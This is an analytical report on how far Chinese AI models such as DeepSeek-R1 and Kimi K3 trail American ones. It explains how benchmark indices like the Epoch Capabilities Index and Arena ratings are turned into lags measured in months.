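# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones since DeepSeek, and whether China could exploit an American pause

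## What it means for Chinese models to trail American ones

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American companies have had the leading models since 2023, and analysts usually state how far Chinese companies trail them in months. Estimates of that gap since the start of 2025 range from a few weeks to about a year. They differ partly because people disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same name for different measurements.

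Most frontier American models come from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek is a research lab in Hangzhou that, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, makes Qwen, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes GLM.

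### DeepSeek and the releases that followed

DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, only in September 2024, and the full o1 in December.

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1. The lab had the base version of V3 attempt mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour led to correct answers in the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage. During training, this experimental version, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its answers were hard to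 read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", priced it at $2.19 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and released it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. A week later investors sold AI stocks, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in one day, a Wall Street record, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. More than a year afterwards Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, wrote that V3 and R1 had "reset the entire conversation around AI". A Chinese lab had reproduced the newest American technique about four months after the public first saw it, and had published its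 method. After that, few people asked whether Chinese labs could build such models, and the debate turned to how long after American labs they would do so.

R1 was also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and run it. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the most advanced American models are closed, so the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. Exceptions include Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered in September 2025 only as a service.

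Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's R1, roughly a fifth as much. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly used R1 to train six smaller models this way. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models, and that Beijing rejects the charge.

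Four Chinese releases come up repeatedly in the argument over the gap:

- 20 January 2025, DeepSeek-R1. The first Chinese reasoning model to draw wide comparison with OpenAI's.
- 6 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's reasoning model had a trillion parameters and open weights, as Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, noted. Thorbecke (2025), in *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*, found it second only to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores.
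- 24 April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 1.6 trillion parameters it was probably the largest open-weight model to date, in the judgement of Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put it about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, going by reasoning benchmarks.
- 16 July 2026, Kimi K3. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model reopened the question of whether China had caught up.

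### Putting different tests on one scale

Measuring how far behind in time a model is requires a number for how good it is. That number comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Averaging benchmark scores is awkward because no model has been tested on every benchmark, and 40% on a hard test can be a better result than 90% on an easy one.

School examiners have the same trouble comparing pupils who sat different papers, and their solution is item response theory. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

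P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a pupil's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, two units to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a statistician looks for the values that best fit the results. If the strongest pupils get a question wrong, its estimated difficulty is high, and anyone who gets it right receives a higher ability estimate. You can compare two pupils who answered none of the same questions, as long as other pupils' results link their test papers.

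The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope for each benchmark, which multiplies the difference between capability and difficulty before it goes into the logistic function. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply around its own difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Moving from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

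The ECI departs from classic item response theory by using a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that question-level results are often unavailable. It also acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, although the underlying answers would be the same. The choice of benchmarks therefore still matters, even though nobody sets their weights by hand.

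### Why points are not months

The ECI scale has no natural units, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on it. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

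A gap in points says how differently two models perform. To turn it into months one has to divide by the speed at which the leader has been improving:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ leader's gain in points per month

That speed has changed. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A three-point gap therefore equals about two and a half months at the newer pace and six months at the older one. So when the leader speeds up, the lag in months can shrink, and the follower can appear to be catching up, even though the gap in performance hasn't changed.

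Scores from different editions of the index are not directly comparable. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.60 in an early edition and 146.47 in the edition of 1 September 2026. That 1.87-point difference equals about a month and a half of frontier progress, enough to distort an estimated lag of a few months. The scores below all come from the September 2026 edition.

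### Looking back and looking ahead

The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "gap" in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, because they can be calculated from past scores alone. The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's future chips, talent and methods.

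The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only when both sides improve at the same speed. If each side's scores follow a straight line, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 12 points a year, while the follower gains 9. The leader passed the follower's present level 6 months ago, but the follower needs another 8 months to reach the leader's present level.

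In an American pause, US companies would stop building models stronger than their current best while Chinese companies carried on. The forward-looking lag would then be the one that matters, because it would be the time China needs to catch up. A backward-looking lag of six months doesn't mean that China would catch up in six months.

### The lag of DeepSeek-R1

R1 makes a good example because it landed between two American models.

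| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | 137.29–140.81 |

The best released American model was below R1's eventual score in September 2024 and above it by 17 December. American capability passed R1's level sometime between those dates, but companies release models in jumps, so no release marks the exact date. Counting from o1 gives a lag of 34 days (1.1 months), which is too short because o1 was clearly better than R1. Counting from o1-mini gives 130 days (4.3 months), which is too long because R1 was better than o1-mini. The releases alone show only that R1's backward-looking lag was between about 1 and 4 months.

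It is often unclear which end of such a range a published figure represents. Epoch AI's own comparison of the two countries measures the lag from the release of the last leading American model that the Chinese one equals or beats, counting scores within one point as equal. By that rule, R1 trailed by 4.3 months. DeepSeek's announcement implies a figure at the other end, since if R1 really was on par with o1, it trailed by 34 days. DeepSeek based that comparison on mathematics, code and reasoning tasks, a narrower set of skills than the ECI is meant to measure.

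To get a single figure for the lag, one can draw a smooth line through the leader's scores and find the date when it passed the follower's score. Epoch AI's line for the frontier since September 2024 passes R1's score of 139.72 at about 14 November 2024, some 67 days before R1's release, so the lag is 2.2 months. scaling01 prefers this method because it favours neither side and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but concedes that the result depends on the type of curve and that a smooth line can hide a real break in the trend.

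The choice of line can matter a lot, as it does for R1. Epoch AI's separate line for non-reasoning models stood at about 134.9 on the day of R1's release, nearly five points below R1, so anyone still using that line would have concluded that China was ahead. The newer line is also drawn with hindsight. It runs through 13 record-setting models, the last of them Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, but 11 of them came out after R1, so an analyst in January 2025 would have had only two points to draw it through.

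R1's score is also uncertain. Reading the two ends of its 90% interval off the same line gives lags of 1.3 and 4.3 months, a range almost as wide as the one from the releases. The 2.2 months is a reasonable central estimate, but I would not rely on the decimal.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. No Chinese model beat R1's score until DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025. The day before that update, the best Chinese model was still at the level that American labs had crossed between September and December 2024, so the same calculation gave a lag of 5.3 to 8.4 months. At R1's launch four months earlier, it had given 1.1 to 4.3 months, using the same R1 and the same two OpenAI models. Most people measure the lag on the day of a Chinese launch, when it is close to the lowest it will be until the next one.

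The forward-looking lag on the day of R1's release could only be forecast then, but it can now be measured. The best American model on the index that day was o1, at 142.67. The first Chinese model to score higher was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, with 144.77, on 25 July 2025, a little over six months after R1's release. If scores within a point of each other count as equal, the May update of R1, at 141.97, matched o1 after 4.2 months. Either way, China took longer to reach o1 than the trend line's backward-looking lag of 2.2 months. By late July 2025, OpenAI had also released o3 and o3-pro, which scored 147.06 and 147.51.

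## The case that the gap has nearly closed

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists among its main findings that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

Few people who hold this view think the best Chinese model equals the best American one. Axios argued that K3 had caught up with models that led the field only weeks earlier, that it cost less, and that anyone would soon be able to download it. American companies might pull ahead again, but China had shown it could close the gap quickly. Washington had assumed a larger lead. As recently as June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide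 with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Much of the argument is about customers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in The Washington Post that the contest was over which country provides "the digital lifeblood of the global economy". A slightly weaker model can win that contest on price. Fortune (2026) reported at K3's launch that it cost $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concluded that open models had caught up "on capability and price", but added that the gap "resets every release cycle". Price matters a great deal to a company choosing a supplier, but evidence of how soon China could build what American labs have now has to come from the scores.

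### What a 2.7% lead on Arena means

The AI Index takes its figure from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

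That percentage means very little, because the zero point on Arena's rating scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about which model voters will prefer, yet the American lead would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would grow to 8.4%.

Only the difference between two ratings carries information. On the standard chess scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

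P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

With a 39-point lead, Claude Opus 4.6 should be preferred to the Chinese model in about 56% of voters' comparisons, excluding ties.

That is a small lead, and much smaller than it used to be. According to Fortune's (2026) coverage of the AI Index, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a gap that large, voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. In the March 2026 ratings, Dola-Seed was only 17 points below OpenAI's best model, which itself trailed Anthropic's by 22. If OpenAI was at the frontier in March, it is hard to argue from Arena ratings that ByteDance was far behind.

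The same ratings give less support to the claim that the gap is still closing. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, so voters would be expected to prefer o1 about 51% of the time. The gap was wider a year later. Stanford HAI accurately describes the gap since early 2025 as fluctuating between near parity and low single digits, but nearly all the narrowing happened before R1.

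A 56% preference rate can still reflect a gap of several months. The top American rating rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap is about five months of progress. This estimate is rough because it assumes steady progress between only two dates, but it shows how misleading the percentage is. By the AI Index's arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.6 was only 7% better than o1, a model from December 2024.

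Arena ratings also measure something narrower than capability. If two models can both answer most of the questions that visitors ask, the votes will split nearly evenly, however much the models differ on harder work. The AI Index itself cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argued that developers can gain an advantage by testing several variants of a model on the site, and that training on Arena-style data improves scores on Arena-based tests. Both American and Chinese developers can do this, so it is unclear which way it biases the gap.

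### Bloomberg's 6%

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measures the gap as the percentage by which Chinese models trail American ones on leading benchmarks. The gap fell to a record low of 6% in June 2026, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The June figure does not include K3, which came out in July. A further Bloomberg analysis in August found that the American lead was narrowing but that the top American systems were still ahead, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026).

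A percentage makes more sense here than on Arena, because most benchmarks have a true zero, the score of a model that gets nothing right. But the same 6% shortfall can describe very different gaps. A follower that scores 47% against the leader's 50% fails 6% more tasks than the leader, while one that scores 84.6% against 90% fails 54% more. As models approach full marks, the percentage shortfall has to shrink, even if one of them remains much less reliable. The Bloomberg series is good evidence that Chinese scores moved closer to American ones between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but it doesn't measure the lag in months.

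### What Kimi K3 achieved

Moonshot AI made K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), claimed less than the headlines did. In it, Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged that users would notice the difference.

The post sets K3 against four American models in a table of 35 benchmark results. Counting the rows gives this record:

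| American model | K3 scored higher | Equal | K3 scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The two OpenAI rows each add up to 34 because one benchmark, DeepSearchQA, appears to have no score for either model. Claude Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June, so K3 comfortably beat a model that had been among the best in the world a few weeks before. K3 won slightly more benchmarks than it lost against GPT-5.6 Sol, although Moonshot still judged Sol the stronger model overall.

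Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and they favour some skills over others. Five appear twice, once with tools and once without, so the 35 rows contain 30 different tests. Four are Moonshot's own. Twelve rows test how well a model understands images, and twenty test coding or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Only three test reasoning and knowledge in text, and K3 did relatively badly there. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, it scored 43.5% without tools, behind Fable 5 at 53.3% and Opus 4.8 at 49.8%.

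The table has no dedicated test of text-only mathematics, no cybersecurity test and no measure of hallucination, meaning how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, even though K3 answered more questions correctly.

Moonshot tested K3 on most of the coding benchmarks with its own agent software, KimiCode, and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards. This could have favored K3, but on DeepSWE, the only benchmark for which Moonshot gives a direct comparison, K3 scored 67.5% with KimiCode and 67.3% with the software that the official leaderboard uses.

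K3 also did well in independent tests. In Arena's blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it came third with a score of 57, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

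The most persuasive result for K3 came from AA-Briefcase, which tests whether models can produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis built the test and keeps it entirely private, so K3 can't have learned the answers in training. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rating of 1,543 for K3, just below Fable 5 at 1,574 and above GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501 and Opus 4.8 at 1,347. K2.6 scored only 816. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

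### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a change of tests

In recent months, a Chinese model came closest to the top of the Artificial Analysis index on 23 October 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to carry out tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Artificial Analysis) lists the model in fourth place with 55 points. *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) reports 58 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) notes that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

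Such scores are comparable only within the same version of the index, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. A model's score can therefore drop without the model getting worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had 52 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and 44 in July. K3 fell from 57 in July to 44 in September.

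| Date (2026) | Version | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 44 | 9 |
| 23–24 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

The September scores come from an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code, a newsletter. K3 had 44 points both then and when K3.1 Pro came out, so the small update to the tests, from version 4.3 to 4.3.2, doesn't seem to have shifted the scale. The gap therefore did shrink from nine points to three, because the best Chinese score rose by 11 points within two months while the best American score rose by 5.

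Four days after K3.1 Pro's release, the gap was 12 points. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched version 5 of the index. K3.1 Pro went from slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind it.

Version 5 gives a quarter of the total weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Four tests count most, at 15% each:

- AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work.
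- FrontierCode 2.0, which asks whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a model's changes to it.
- Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that models carry out by typing commands.
- AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises made-up answers.

Agentic tasks make up 60% of the total weight. Tests with private questions or answers also make up 60%, a majority for the first time. In version 4.2, released in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given more weight to held-out tests, whose questions developers cannot see, "to prevent gaming".

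Four tests, all new or revised in version 5, account for about 11 of the 12 points when the difference on each test is multiplied by its weight. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and K3.1 Pro scored 34%, which accounts for 3.75 points. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, adds 3.1 points (68% against 37%), and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, adds 1.6 (61% against 45%). On FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 scored 46% and no open-weight model scored above 28%, which adds at least 2.7.

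On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that stayed in the index, K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model. Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had reported a lower score of 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

So K3.1 Pro was level with the best American models at some kinds of coding and well behind them in science and difficult factual knowledge. That profile can produce a gap of 3 points or 12, depending on how the subjects are weighted. The totals alone don't show whether K3.1 Pro fell further behind because the new questions were private or because they were harder. K3's result on AA-Briefcase suggests privacy is not the whole explanation.

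The version 5 results also show how much this case depends on Moonshot. The company had not yet released the weights of K3.1 Pro by 27 October. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, each scored 32 points, below Claude Haiku 5.5's 36.

### The lag in days

Because the Intelligence Index changes so often, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5. The new index puts older and newer models on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to measure how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public.

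By this count, R1 trailed by 130 days, K3 by 95 and K3.1 Pro by 64. The launch-day lag across these three Chinese models therefore halved in less than two years, which is probably the best numerical evidence that the gap is closing. But the figures depend heavily on the index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same rule puts R1 only 34 days behind, counted from o1. By that measure, the lag has shrunk since R1 only if K3.1 Pro's is under 34 days on the same index.

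K3.1 Pro's lag also grew after its launch, as R1's had. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when it became available as a service on 23 October. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

By then Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index against 337 for K3.1 Pro. The release raised the level that Chinese companies now have to reach, so it affects the forward-looking lag but not the 93 days, which is a backward-looking lag.

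Other long-run comparisons on the Intelligence Index show a similar narrowing. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag of the best open models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Most of the record-setting open models were Chinese. But the series measures the lag only when an open model sets a new record, which is when the lag is shortest.

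In June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the same kind of trend line in *Prediction* and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but did not take the forecast very seriously. Repeating the calculation for each of 18 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend over the whole period. The shrinking lag on the headline index was due in large part to coding, where models had improved most. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count.

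## The case for a steady lag of several months

A third view, between the claims that China has caught up and that it remains far behind, is that Chinese companies trail American ones by a roughly constant lag. A strong Chinese release shortens the lag for a few weeks, then American companies advance and it returns to about half a year.

The main evidence is Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which uses data up to December 2025. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. It measured the lag for every day of the period, so the average includes the long stretches between Chinese launches. The 14-month maximum was the gap between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

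### How the index is built

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how ability relates to a model's release date, developer or training compute. If Chinese models trail American ones by a regular distance on the index, that pattern therefore comes from the test results.

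To qualify, a model must score between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks. Scores near 0% or 100% reveal little, because a much weaker or much stronger model would have scored almost the same.

Epoch AI then converts the raw abilities to the ECI scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed scores:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model's raw ability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's) ÷ (GPT-5's raw ability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's)

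The uncertainty interval around any other score therefore describes that model's position relative to these two.

The same equations can also convert ECI scores into predicted test results. In September 2026, Kimi K3 had an ECI of 157.3 and Claude Fable 5 had 162.5. Those scores predict results of about 72% for K3 and 80% for Fable 5 on WeirdML, and 92% and 97% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. A five-point ECI gap can therefore look small on a test that both models mostly pass, even though the American frontier takes more than four months to gain five points.

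Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and its researchers helped write the paper, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index belongs to Epoch AI, but a company whose models it ranks helped develop the method.

### The lag since DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI's newer scores, from 1 September 2026, extend the data by eight months. The table below lists the Chinese models since R1 that raised the highest Chinese score by at least one point. For each model, it gives the backward-looking lag on the day before launch and on launch day, measured against Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier.

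| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | Lag the day before (months) | Lag on launch day (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | – | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
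| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 8.3 | 5.1 |

R1 has no figure for the day before because the previous best Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, scored below the start of the line.

The daily lag averaged 6.3 months from R1's launch to 1 September 2026, close to the seven months in the older study. The average rose from 5.4 months in 2025 to 7.6 months in the first eight months of 2026. On this index, China fell further behind from mid-2025 until the spring of 2026, while its scores on Bloomberg's measure got closer to American ones. K3 then cut the lag by more than three months in a day. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag was back up to 6.7 months.

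The same scores give the forward-looking lag in retrospect, as the time China took to beat each American record. For the ten records from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, the lag averaged 6.5 months, ranging from 3.8 months for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4 months for o3. Three later American records were still unbeaten on 1 September. The oldest, GPT-5.4 Pro's, had stood for almost six months.

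The lag has varied by a factor of two or more, but it has kept returning to between six and nine months before the next big Chinese release. Those who call the lag steady are right about that range, but it is not a constant seven months.

### Open models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Several of the best-known figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by three months on average, or about seven ECI points. Its next analysis covered 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months, or eight points.

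The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The more uncertain the open model's score, the easier this test is to pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months. Dividing the eight-point gap by the frontier's recent speed of 14 points a year gives nearly seven months. For the first five months of 2026, six or seven months is a better summary than four.

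Open models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese ones today, but they were a worse one in the past. In July 2024 the best open model was an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has an ECI of 129.0, compared with 125.3 for the best Chinese model at the time. The October 2025 average went back to January 2023, so it partly measures how far Meta was behind OpenAI, which is one reason it is so much shorter than the seven months for China.

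More recently, the error has sometimes made the Chinese lag look longer than it was. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that Alibaba has usually kept its largest models closed. Its Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6, then the best open Chinese model. Anyone who looked only at open models would have overestimated the lag by about two months. The difference between the best open and closed Chinese models shrank when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and disappeared with K3.

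### Placing Kimi K3

K3 had no ECI score when Moonshot announced it, but the independent blogger who writes as scaling01 estimated one within days, in July 2026. scaling01 first converted K3's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into ECI points, using models that had scores on both, and got 158.3. Epoch AI then published some early test results, including one on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 then fitted an ECI score directly to these results and some of Moonshot's own, and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

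That put K3 between two American models:

- GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February 2026, had a slightly lower score. It was 161 days old when K3 came out, or 5.3 months.
- GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March 2026, had a higher score. It was 133 days old, or 4.4 months.

K3's backward-looking lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months, and probably near the top of that range because K3 had barely passed GPT-5.3 Codex. scaling01 also fitted a line to each country's best models and found the lines 6.1 months apart. This figure depends less on K3's own score, so it is a better guide to the usual lag than to K3's.

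The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 preferred the ECI because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, while agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the other index at the time.

The September scores put K3 at 157.3, almost two points above the blogger's estimate. Its neighbours' scores had also changed, but K3 was still between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the estimated lag was still 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3 was now about halfway between them, which suggests a lag of 4.9 months. Epoch AI's trend line gives 5.1 months. The 90% interval for K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months on that line.

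The ECI also helps explain why people said in July that K3 was only weeks behind. Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, scored 157.7, almost the same as K3. But Opus 4.8 was not at the frontier when Anthropic released it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro was four points ahead of Opus 4.8. K3 had caught up with one leading company's recent flagship, but its lag behind the overall leader was several months longer.

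The blogger thezvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that K3 didn't break the pattern, because its preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line. K3's later score weakens that argument. A straight line through the Chinese records from R1 to Qwen3.7-Max would have reached about 153 by mid-July, four points below K3. Other Chinese companies soon got close to K3, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scoring 156.4 on 2 August and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring 155.2 on 13 August. K3 was therefore probably not a fluke, and the typical lag may now be shorter than it was in the spring. These scores predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't show whether the improvement lasted into the autumn.

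### What insiders think

DeepSeek estimated its own lag at 3 to 6 months when it released V4 in April 2026, and a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is. The estimate rests on reasoning tests, where V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both about two months old at the time. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports an internal evaluation of agentic work, in which V4 Pro beat the seven-month-old Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached the five-month-old Claude Opus 4.5.

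V4 Pro did worse on the ECI. It scored 149.2 in the September 2026 edition, a score the frontier trend line had reached in mid-July 2025, about nine months before V4's release. That lag is closer to the eight months that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in spring 2026 than to DeepSeek's own figure. Moonshot had released a stronger Chinese model, K2.6, four days before V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's lag is not the same as China's.

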